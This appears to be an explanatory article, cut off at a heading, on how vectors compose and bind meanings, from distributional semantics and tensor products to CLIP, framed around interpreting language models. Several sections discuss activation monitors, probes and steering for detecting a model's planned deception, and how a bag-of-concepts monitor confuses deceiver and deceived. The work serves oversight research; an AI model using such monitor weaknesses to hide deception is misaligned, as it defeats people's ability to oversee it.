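# Composition and Binding in Vectors: What Earlier Research Implies for Interpreting Language Models

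## Word meanings, network activations and the binding problem

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and researchers in several fields use vectors to represent meaning. In computational linguistics, a vector can stand for a word. Inside a large language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, vectors hold whatever the network has computed about the text so far. A single concept is fairly easy to represent this way, but a structured meaning, such as who did what to whom, is harder because the simplest ways of combining vectors keep the parts and lose their arrangement. From the 1980s on, semanticists (who study linguistic meaning) and connectionists (who model thinking with neural networks) developed several ways around this problem. Researchers who now try to read the vectors inside language models, partly to oversee those models, face many of the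 same difficulties.

### Word vectors

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, a survey of the vector models that rest on it, credit the linguist Zellig Harris, writing in 1954, and J. R. Firth, who put it in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The idea turns into a procedure almost directly. Choose some context words, go through a body of text, and count how often each of them turns up near the word of interest. The counts, in a fixed order, are that word's vector. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, gives a miniature case in which "near" means "in the same sentence":

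| | furry | pet | stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| snake | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For "dog" and "cat", the inner product is 2·3 + 2·1 + 1·0 = 8 and the lengths are 3 and √10, so the cosine is about 0.84. The cosine is 0.71 for "dog" and "snake" and only 0.22 for "cat" and "snake". The column headed "furry" records the word's use as a context for other words, not its meaning, which would need a row of its own.

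Real systems weight the counts so that informative contexts matter more, and their tables are far larger. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) mentions using tens of thousands of context words and up to a billion words of text. It also cites a system whose nearest nouns to "introduction" include "launch", "implementation" and "advent". Turney and Pantel report that a vector system from 2003 scored 92.5% on multiple-choice synonym questions from a standard test of English for foreign students, on which people averaged 64.5%.

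Counting contexts doesn't work for whole sentences, because most sentences occur only once in any corpus. Grefenstette concludes that a sentence's vector has to be composed from the vectors of its words by some operation. Document search long worked without a sophisticated operation of this kind. A classic search engine represents a document as a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not the order (in mathematics, a bag is a set that allows repeats). Turney and Pantel find that this works surprisingly well for telling what a document is about. However, because it ignores word order, it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector.

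### Functions and arguments

Logicians and philosophers had long used the principle of compositionality to describe what composition should achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the principle as follows: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The main reason to believe it is that people understand sentences they have never met before. Opponents point to expressions whose meaning seems to change with the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though the meanings of their parts show no such change.

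Gottlob Frege's treatment of "Caesar conquered Gaul" shows how a theory can satisfy the principle. The names refer to objects, and the verb refers to a function that takes two objects in order and returns a truth value. For example, conquered(Caesar, Gaul) is true and conquered(Cicero, Gaul) is false. Because the order matters, conquered(Gaul, Caesar) can have a different truth value from conquered(Caesar, Gaul).

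Richard Montague, a mathematical logician, extended this method in the 1970s to substantial fragments of English, pairing every rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives simple examples. If "walk" denotes the set of walkers and "sing" the set of singers, then "walk and sing" denotes the overlap of the two sets, so anyone who walks and sings also walks. A name can also be treated as a function. "John" takes a property and returns true if John has it, so applying "John" to "sing" yields sing(John). "Every man" is a function of the same type that returns true if all men have the property, which explains why "John" and "every man" can both come before "is singing".

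Semantics of this kind captures exactly how the arrangement of words affects a sentence's meaning, but it doesn't capture how similar words are in meaning. "Dog" and "cat" are two symbols, no closer to each other than "dog" and "steam engine". Grefenstette adds that someone has to supply the domain of objects and say which statements hold in it, which leaves open how a system could learn meanings from text. Coecke and colleagues describe the symbolic approach as compositional but only qualitative, and the distributional approach as quantitative but non-compositional.

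### Reading the inside of a language model

A language model first splits its input, such as "the model plans to deceive the user", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with a vector of numbers, which the network's layers update in sequence. An activation is the vector that one layer computes for one token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In this design each token has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings, write it out as a sum:

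h(layer L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. The attention parts bring in information from other tokens, and the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each token's vector separately. So at the token "user", the stream starts with little more than the word itself, and later layers can add the information that this user is the target of a plan.

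The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature, in the common sense of the word, is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept, such as deception. (Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly, to allow for curved shapes as well as straight directions.) The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is, roughly, a weighted sum of feature vectors. For the last token of the example, with invented weights, it might look like this:

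h ≈ 0.9 · deception + 0.7 · planning + 0.8 · user + 0.6 · model + …

The inner product of h with the deception vector then estimates how strongly deception is present. The hypothesis has considerable support, because tools built on it often work. It also has known counterexamples, such as features that interact nonlinearly, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

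Superposition means storing several vectors in one by adding them. Networks seem to take this further and use more features than their activations have dimensions. For example, three arrows of length 1, pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8, can represent three features in two dimensions. The inner product of any two arrows is −0.5. A feature's reading is the inner product of its arrow with the stored sum. If only the first arrow is stored, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5. If the first two are stored, each reads 0.5 and the third reads −1, so it is still clear which are present. If all three are stored, they cancel to zero. The noise that stored items add to each other's readings is called crosstalk. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) explains that the scheme relies on two assumptions, that only a few features are present at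 once and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions. However, Barez and colleagues note that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can arise in other ways.

A linear probe, one of four tools that recur in work on activations, is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text as involving deception or not, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries that separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activation, but the network may not use it.

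A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the columns of D are the dictionary's feature vectors and z lists how much of each to use. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. On the running example, an SAE might return four entries with sizeable weights and thousands of zeros. A person or another model still has to interpret the four entries, usually from the texts on which each is strongest. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or may play no part in what the network does.

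The other two tools intervene on the network. One of them, steering, adds a multiple of a feature vector to the residual stream while the network runs. If adding the deception vector makes the continuation more deceitful, the direction has some causal role. Wattenberg and Viégas point to several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose a network is given "the user plans to deceive the model", is asked who the target is, and answers "the model". A researcher then copies in an activation from a run on "the model plans to deceive the user". If the answer changes to "the user", that activation held information about who deceives whom.

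### Same concepts, different roles

Those two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a list of the concepts present (model, user, planning, deceiving) can be the same for both, with or without weights. The sentences differ only in roles. A role is a place in a structure, here deceiver or deceived, and a filler is the element that occupies it. In function notation, one sentence contains deceive(model, user) and the other contains deceive(user, model), where the first argument is also the one doing the planning.

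Binding means representing which filler goes with which role, or more generally which items belong together. Unbinding reverses this by recovering a filler from a composed vector, given the filler's role. A bag of concepts is a representation or readout that gives the concepts without their relations. The binding problem is how a network can represent those relations as well as the concepts.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the problem with fruit. Suppose a network represents colour with one set of features and shape with another. A red apple and a green pear shown together activate the features for red, green, apple and pear, but so would a green apple and a red pear. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named this ambiguity the "superposition catastrophe" in 1986, and Frank Rosenblatt had described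 a simple form of it in 1961. Greff and colleagues argue that weak binding is the root cause of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do. Language models have improved greatly since the paper was published, but its division of the problem is still useful.

The binding problem has three parts. Segregation forms meaningful entities from unstructured input. Representation keeps the information about each entity together and separate from information about the others, in a common format that allows comparison. Composition uses the entities to build new inferences, predictions and behaviour. Most of the paper's examples are visual, but its notion of an object also covers spoken words, concepts and goals. Applying these three parts to the deception sentences goes beyond the paper. Segregation looks easy there because "the model" and "the user" are already separate words. It would be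 harder in a long transcript where "I", "the assistant" and "it" might all refer to the same party. Representation would mean keeping the role of deceiver tied to the model and not to the user. Composition would include inferring that the user is the one who needs a warning.

A transformer receives information about word order and keeps a separate vector for every token, so it starts with more than a sum of words. Language models also routinely answer questions about who did what to whom, so the bindings must be somewhere in the computation. Greff and colleagues count transformer-style attention models among the systems with "slots", separate places for separate objects, which suggests that some of the binding may be spread over several tokens. A tool that looks at one token's activation, or that returns only a list of features, could then miss a relation that the network represents.

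### What oversight needs

Barez and colleagues cite intents hidden from a model's outputs, such as deception, as a case where observing behaviour is not enough and someone has to examine the model's internals. An activation monitor reads a running model's activations to flag what the model may be planning or assuming. When using such a monitor, the two sentences call for opposite responses. If the model plans to deceive the user, someone should stop it, but if the user plans to deceive the model, for instance by posing as an administrator, a model whose activations register this is working as it should.

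A monitor that reads only a bag of concepts would raise the same alarm in both cases. Its operators could accept false alarms whenever a user tries to trick the model, or raise the threshold and risk missing the case they built the monitor for. Steering has a similar weakness. If the same feature represents deception in both sentences, turning it down to make a model more honest might also make the model worse at detecting when someone is lying to it.

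### Three traditions of building structure in

Three research traditions set out to represent structure in vectors. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave the connectionist tradition its mathematical form. The work began as a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that connectionist models cannot represent structure adequately. Earlier networks had mostly given each position its own block of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven blocks, one for each letter in view. Smolensky wanted to represent strings, trees and sentences as patterns in which every unit could help represent every constituent, with roles (such as positions in a string) spread across the units as widely as their fillers (the symbols in those positions).

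In the 1990s Tony Plate, Pentti Kanerva and Ross Gayler changed the operations for binding and unbinding, and founded what is now the vector-symbolic tradition. Its main aim was to give the vector for a whole structure no more dimensions than the vectors for its parts. The third tradition came from linguistics. Coecke and colleagues wanted grammar to determine how word vectors combine, and sentences of every grammatical form to have vectors in the same space, so that any two could be compared with an inner product. Their 2010 paper set out the mathematics and left the implementation for later.

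In all three cases people chose the roles and the binding operation, so they knew how to undo it. In a language model, training determines both, and researchers don't know in advance how to undo the binding. Smolensky anticipated a similar problem when some colleagues expected networks simply to learn their own representations of language. He replied that people would still have to explain how the representations worked, and that observation alone had already proved inadequate for much simpler networks. Wattenberg and Viégas similarly argue that the older binding schemes may give people an understandable approximation of current models, even if they do not capture everything a network does.

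## Adding vectors and what a sum leaves out

The simplest way to make a vector for a phrase is to add the vectors of its words. Averaging them is equivalent for most purposes, since it changes only the length of the result, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, described averaging as the most common method at the time. It had worked well enough for grading essays and measuring a text's coherence, but hardly anyone had compared it with alternatives on more than a few hand-picked examples.

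### Sums and products

Mitchell and Lapata started from a very general formula, p = f(u, v, R, K). Here p is the phrase's vector, u and v are the word vectors, R is the grammatical relation between the words, and K is any background knowledge. To get something testable, they studied one grammatical relation at a time, left out K, and required p to have the same dimensions as u and v. If f is also linear, there are two families of models:

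- additive: p = Au + Bv
- multiplicative: p = Cuv

A and B are matrices that set how much each word contributes. C is a three-way table of weights that turns the products of entries of u and v into entries of p. The simplest member of each family works entry by entry, with pᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ for addition and pᵢ = uᵢ · vᵢ for multiplication.

Suppose the context words are "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey", and the (invented) counts are (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) for "horse" and (1, 8, 4, 4, 0) for "run". The sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and the product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). The sum keeps every context that occurs with either word, while the product keeps only the contexts they share, here mostly "stable" and "gallop", which fit the sense in which horses run. Keeping only shared contexts is attractive because a phrase is usually more specific than its words. *Composition in Distributional Models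 of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) gives the example of a brown cow, which isn't something halfway between brown and cow.

### Word order and the inner product of two sums

Neither operation depends on order. Take the vectors for "dog" (2, 2, 1) and "cat" (3, 1, 0) from the miniature table in the previous section, and invent the vector (1, 0, 2) for "chases". Then:

dog + chases + cat = (6, 3, 3) = cat + chases + dog

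Multiplication gives (6, 0, 0) for both sentences. Longer sentences have the same problem. Mitchell and Lapata quote a pair of sentences from the 1990s that use the same words. In one, an office worker with a drinking problem hits the bottle, and in the other, a drunken office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle.

A sum also limits what a comparison of two phrases can measure. Zanzotto, Ferrone and Baroni (2015), in *When the Whole Is Not Greater Than the Combination of Its Parts*, expand the inner product of two summed phrases:

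⟨tall + boy, red + cat⟩ = ⟨tall, red⟩ + ⟨tall, cat⟩ + ⟨boy, red⟩ + ⟨boy, cat⟩

Every term compares one word with one other word, so composition adds no information to the word vectors. The expansion also includes terms that make little sense, such as the comparison of "tall" with "cat". Comparing (dog, cat) with the reversed pair (cat, dog) gives 8 + 9 + 10 + 8 = 35, the same score as comparing (dog, cat) with itself.

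Zanzotto and colleagues show that this kind of decomposition fails for a simple neural model that adds the word vectors and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The nonlinear step still can't restore word order, because it comes after the sum.

### How well the simple models match human judgements

The 2008 experiment tested whether composition selects the right sense of a verb. "Ran" means something like "galloped" in "the horse ran" and something like "dissolved" in "the colour ran". Mitchell and Lapata collected 15 such verbs, each with four subjects and two near-synonyms like these, and 49 volunteers rated how similar the resulting sentences were. Simple addition failed to separate the pairs that should match from those that shouldn't, giving both an average similarity of 0.59. Multiplication gave 0.42 for the matching pairs and 0.28 for the others. The rank correlation with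 individual ratings (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.04 for addition, 0.17 for multiplication and 0.19 for a weighted mixture of the two. The volunteers' agreement with one another was only 0.40, so the task was hard for people too.

The 2010 experiment used two-word phrases of three kinds, with 108 pairs of each. "Vast amount" and "large quantity" should get a high rating, for example, and "practical difficulty" and "cold air" a low one. These are the correlations with human ratings when the word vectors came from simple co-occurrence counts:

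| Model | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Tensor product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Circular convolution | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Main word only | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Multiplication did best or close to it, and on noun–noun phrases it agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. These results depended on the kind of word vector. With vectors that recorded a word's topics, addition did at least as well on every type of phrase and clearly better on adjective–noun phrases (0.37 versus 0.25). Most entries in a topic vector are close to zero, so multiplying two topic vectors loses a lot of information.

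The tensor product and circular convolution, which later sections explain, are operations that connectionists used for binding. Their poor performance here is only weak evidence of how well they bind. Mitchell and Lapata note that circular convolution is meant for random vectors and is designed so that the two parts can be recovered later. Judging whether two phrases have similar meanings requires a blend of the parts instead. Mitchell and Lapata also concede that none of the representations they tested has parts that one could interpret separately.

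### Did the tests require structure?

Blacoe and Lapata (2012), in *A Comparison of Vector-based Representations for Semantic Composition*, compared addition and multiplication with a recursive autoencoder, a neural network that follows a sentence's parse tree and merges two vectors at a time. The network learns to merge vectors so that it can reconstruct them from the result. Blacoe and Lapata tried each of the three methods with three kinds of word vector.

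On the 2010 phrases, multiplying simple count vectors gave the best results overall (0.48, 0.50 and 0.35), and the autoencoder never scored above 0.31. In the second test, the systems had to judge whether two sentences from a Microsoft corpus were paraphrases. Always answering yes scores 66.5%. The best system based on addition reached 73.5%, the best based on multiplication 73.0%, and the best based on the autoencoder 70.3%. Blacoe and Lapata concluded that simple methods are best.

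Structure contributes relatively little to meaning in tasks such as finding documents on a topic. It probably matters more in language generally, and people clearly use it when they read. A 1989 experiment that Mitchell and Lapata cite found that "the auto accident drew a large crowd of people" primed readers for a related word within it, while a scrambled version did not.

A better explanation is that a system could do well on these tests without representing structure. The phrase test compared each adjective–noun phrase only with other adjective–noun phrases, so the roles were the same on both sides, and no pairs differed only in word order. In the paraphrase test, the two best simple systems gave their classifier four numbers: the cosine between the summed or multiplied sentence vectors, the two sentence lengths, and a count of shared words. Their scores, about seven points above always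 answering yes, show how well a system can do using word content. Some systems that used syntax scored higher. The original version of the autoencoder, which had an extra step for comparing all parts of the two sentences, had scored 76.8%.

### A matrix for each position

The general additive formula can account for word order. Weighted addition, p = αu + βv, does so partly, because swapping the words changes the result when α and β differ. But if α is 0.4 and β is 0.6, a feature with the value 0.4 in the sum could have the value 1 in the first word and 0 in the second, or 0 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires multiplying the word vectors by matrices that do more than rescale them.

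The most cautious choice is to give each position its own block of entries, as NETtalk did for letters. "Dog" then "cat" becomes (2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 0), and the reverse becomes (3, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1). The inner product of these two vectors is 16, and that of each with itself is 19, so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.84. The cross terms disappear because the inner product now compares the first word only with the first and the second only with the second. Zanzotto and colleagues derive the same result for any position matrices that preserve lengths and angles and keep the positions nearly perpendicular.

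Blocks make the vector longer with every position. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the version that keeps the length fixed:

r = Ax + By

A and B are now random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The vectors x and y are themselves sums of features. To find out whether the first item has feature v, one takes the inner product of r with Av:

⟨r, Av⟩ = ⟨Ax, Av⟩ + ⟨By, Av⟩ = ⟨x, v⟩ + ⟨By, Av⟩

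The first term is the reading that x would give alone, since A preserves angles. The second is crosstalk from y. Using Bv instead of Av reads the second item in the same way. If v stands for "doctor", Av could mean a doctor as agent and Bv a doctor as patient.

In n dimensions the crosstalk has a typical size of |y|/√n, where |y| is the length of y. Suppose n is 1,000 and each item has ten features of weight 1. The length of y is then about 3.2 and the crosstalk about 0.1, which is easy to tell from a true reading of 1. With 100 positions instead of two, the other 99 items contribute 990 features, and the crosstalk grows to about 1, so a single reading can't reliably show whether a feature is present.

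Wattenberg and Viégas see a resemblance to transformer attention, which also adds up vectors that have passed through learned matrices. The match is loose because each attention matrix carries only part of a vector, the network has nonlinear steps, and nothing guarantees that different matrices keep their outputs separate. If networks do something similar, a sparse autoencoder might list the same concept once for each position. A later section examines this possibility.

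### Attributes and objects in CLIP

The clearest modern examples of models that behave like sums are systems that match images to text, such as CLIP, released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for captions, and each returns a single vector. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers it for other captions. Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder.

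Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues, in papers that first appeared in 2022, found that CLIP was poor at telling which attribute goes with which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) repeated this kind of test in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP has to choose between the correct caption and "a blue square and an orange triangle". Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. CLIP was correct 56% of the time on one set of synthetic images and 50–51% on two others.

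These results could mean that the encoders never represent the pairing, or that the image and text encoders represent it in ways that don't match. To tell which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the colour of a given object, using the image vectors alone or the caption vectors alone. On combinations held out of training, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text, with chance at 12%. The researchers then trained a single matrix to apply to the caption vectors, leaving both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing between the two captions rose from 58% to 95%. A fixed matrix can't create information about a particular caption, so the pairing must already have been in the vectors.

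A good probe score is weak evidence that training taught a network to bind anything. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Their follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), reports that probes recovered whole objects 60% of the time from an untrained text encoder's embeddings of captions.

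The follow-up also found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is approximately the sum of a vector for each object. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives roughly the vector for the same scene with the cube's color changed. Each object vector is mostly a sum of its concepts, such as "red" plus "cube". Concepts alone account for up to 84% of the variance in caption vectors and 71% in image vectors, and whole objects account for about ten percentage points more. That small remainder contains the information about which concepts belong to the same object. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept part, probes could no longer identify the concepts but still identified 99% of the objects in captions and 85% in images.

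This may explain why matching fails, although the connection to the older algebra is an inference. If two vectors are both mostly sums of concepts, their inner product is mostly the sum of the similarities between those concepts, which is the same for the original and swapped captions.

The remainder doesn't seem to follow a reusable rule, either. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the concepts in each object. For objects left out of training, the predicted vectors usually had the right concepts but rarely the right pairings, and accuracy on images never exceeded 20%. CLIP behaves as if it had memorised each combination separately. If it did, nothing would make its two encoders produce matching vectors for a new combination, so the 2025 diagnosis of simple misalignment seems too optimistic for unfamiliar objects.

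A single vector can do better, as Uselis and colleagues found when they trained similar pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, raising the share seen in training from 30% to 40% took accuracy on unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. A purely additive formula couldn't reproduce the pairings in these models, but a formula that added entry-by-entry products of concept vectors could. This formula is close in form to the multiplicative model of 2008. The important difference is that the vectors being multiplied are learned separately for the first and second object, so the product depends on which concept belongs to which object.

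CLIP's training provides little pressure to learn anything similar. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, analyses a simplified version of the objective, with one wrong caption per image. Any scoring rule can be replaced with one that ignores pairings, and the training loss rises by at most (π + π′) · log 2, plus a term that is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. Here π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ is the share that happen to contain the same words as the correct one. If the two add up to one in 10,000, binding improves the loss by at most about 0.00007. Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 released models and found that a caption and its swap were only 25–35% as far apart as they could be while staying equally close to a neutral list of the same words. The model that came closest to this maximum had been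 trained on swapped captions.

### Scores that word content can explain

A text encoder that depends only on which words occur gives the same vector to a caption and to a version with two words swapped, so Lo can prove that the encoder scores exactly at chance on such pairs. Few other test items have such an exact baseline. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real images with subtly wrong captions, Koishigarina and colleagues report that the original CLIP scored 80% when the wrong caption replaced a word, 73% when it added one, and 62% when it swapped two. Only the swap score is very informative about binding, and averaging the three scores would hide it.

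Even a test built around pairings can have a shortcut. *TIE* (2026), a paper on making image generators follow their captions, examined attention between attribute words and object words in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder. Attention strength separated correct from incorrect pairs with an AUC of 0.98 (the probability that a correct pair outranks an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance). But English adjectives usually stand right next to their nouns, and the AUC fell to 0.65 once the analysis removed the effect of distance between the words.

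The same precautions apply to a probe for deception in a language model. To show that the probe detects who deceives whom, researchers need to test it on sentences about a deceitful model and on the same sentences with the two roles swapped, in wordings where the deceiver doesn't always come first. They should also fit the same probe to an untrained network for comparison.

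## Tensor products: pairing each element with its position

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued from such regularities that the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where psychologists describe thinking. Smolensky answered with tensor products, which multiply a filler's vector by a role's vector to give each pairing its own vector.

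### The systematicity argument

Systematicity is the tendency of related mental abilities to occur together. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it by supposing that people think in a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with its own grammar. Guarini (1996) explains in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that if this grammar allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, then anyone with the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" can form "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary".

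Networks in general don't provide the same guarantee. A designer could include a unit that activates for "John loves Mary" but none for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a language of thought, much as a computer's circuits run a program. But in that case the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only implement them. So connectionists would either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they hoped to replace.

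### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky begins by describing a structure as an unordered set of filler-role pairs. For "John loves Mary", the pairs are John as subject, loves as verb and Mary as object. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table containing every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. If f has n entries and r has m, the table has n × m entries, which one can also write out as a single long vector. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these products:

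S = John ⊗ subject + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ object

or, in general, S = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Adding the products in a different order gives the same sum, but the sum still preserves the roles because each product encodes its filler's role. Swapping John and Mary changes two of the products and therefore S. The same procedure produces the vectors for all four sentences about John and Mary, which is how Smolensky's scheme accounts for systematicity.

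The separate blocks of entries in the previous section are a special case of the tensor product. If the first role is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), then dog ⊗ first has the vector for the filler "dog" in its first column and zeros in its second. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist representations of structure are also special cases. Using role vectors with no zero entries spreads every filler over all the columns. It also lets similar roles have similar vectors, so that what a network learns about the third position in a list, for example, can carry over to the fourth.

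The similarity between two bound pairs is the product of two ordinary similarities:

⟨f ⊗ r, g ⊗ s⟩ = ⟨f, g⟩ · ⟨r, s⟩

Perpendicular roles therefore remove the cross terms, as separate blocks do, and overlapping roles restore them in proportion to the overlap. For instance, suppose the two fillers are perpendicular, the roles have a cosine of 0.6, and all filler and role vectors have length 1. Then the vector for the pair and the vector for the same pair in reverse order also have a cosine of 0.6.

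### Recovering a filler

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role rᵢ then has a dual vector uᵢ, whose inner product is 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role in the structure. Taking the inner product of each row of S with uᵢ gives

S uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ ⟨rⱼ, uᵢ⟩ = fᵢ

Every term except the right one disappears. The duals come from inverting the matrix of role vectors.

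A small example uses two roles that are not perpendicular, deceiver = (1, 0) and deceived = (0.6, 0.8). The fillers are model = (1, 0) and user = (0, 2). To represent the model deceiving the user, multiply and add:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| model ⊗ deceiver | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| user ⊗ deceived | (0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| S (the sum) | (1, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |

The dual of the deceiver role is (1, −0.75), because its inner product is 1 with the deceiver role (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the deceived role (0.6, 0.8). Its inner products with the two rows of S are 1 and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, which gives (1, 0), the vector for the model. The dual of the deceived role is (0, 1.25), and the same calculation gives (0, 2), the vector for the user.

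Now suppose someone unbinds with the role vector itself, (1, 0), instead of its dual. The result is (1, 1.2), which is the model's vector plus 0.6 times the user's. To interpret it, one would find the closest match in a codebook, a list of the known filler vectors. The cosine is 0.64 with the model's vector and 0.77 with the user's, so this method wrongly identifies the user as the deceiver. The user's vector is the closer match because it is twice as long as the model's. If both vectors had length 1, the result would be (1, 0.6), and the closest match would correctly be the model's.

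Smolensky gives the general rule for this kind of crosstalk. When role i serves as its own unbinding vector, the filler of role j intrudes with a weight of cos θ · |rⱼ|/|rᵢ|, where θ is the angle between the two roles. Perpendicular roles cause no error. For random role vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, the average absolute weight of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.025 when N is 1,000. At about 40 bindings, the absolute weights of the intrusions add up to the weight of the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the limit would be closer to 1,000 bindings. In either case, accuracy declines gradually as bindings are added, whereas a system with one block per role has no room for an extra item.

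Dual vectors remove the crosstalk, but they can magnify errors when S is only approximate, as it would be in any description of a trained network. For two roles of length 1 separated by an angle θ, each dual has length 1/sin θ. If cos θ is 0.99, that length is about 7, so unbinding can magnify an error in S about sevenfold.

Unbinding uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a linear probe can do it. To check whether the deceiver has feature v, one adds up the entries of S with weights v ⊗ u, where u is the dual of the deceiver role. If a language model's activations had this form, a linear probe could distinguish a deceitful model from a deceitful user. But a successful probe wouldn't show that the activations have this form, because many other codes would also allow a linear probe to succeed.

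### Trees and the growth of the vector

Some structures contain other structures. *Neurocompositional computing*, a 2022 article by Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, gives the example of "unlockable", which can mean "not able to be locked", [un [lock able]], or "able to be unlocked", [[un lock] able]. Both have the same parts in the same order, so a role such as "second part" can't distinguish the two meanings, and the role has to specify a path through the tree instead.

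One way to do this is to build each path out of two basic roles, L for the left part and R for the right part, and to bind repeatedly:

- [un [lock able]] = un ⊗ L + lock ⊗ L ⊗ R + able ⊗ R ⊗ R
- [[un lock] able] = un ⊗ L ⊗ L + lock ⊗ R ⊗ L + able ⊗ R

Here lock ⊗ L ⊗ R means that "lock" is the left part of the right part. Products with different numbers of factors have different sizes, so each depth of the tree needs its own block of entries.

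A single matrix can extract the right branch of any such tree. It removes the final R from every product that ends in R and sends every product that ends in L to zero. Applying it to the first tree leaves lock ⊗ L + able ⊗ R, the vector for "lockable". Smolensky proves that extracting either branch and joining two trees into a larger one are all linear operations, and the same matrices work whatever words the trees contain.

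The price is size. If fillers have n dimensions and the basic roles have m, an item at depth d needs n · mᵈ entries. With 300-dimensional fillers, the deepest block grows as follows:

| Depth | Two-dimensional roles | Ten-dimensional roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 30 million |
| 10 | 307,200 | 3 trillion |

Keeping left and right independent requires at least two dimensions. Even with two, the number of entries doubles with each level of the tree, because the number of possible positions doubles and the representation has entries for every position, filled or not. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions would run out of room after three or four levels. Smolensky listed this "potentially prohibitive growth" as an unsolved problem. A later section covers binding methods that keep the vector at a fixed width.

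### Role vectors as matrices

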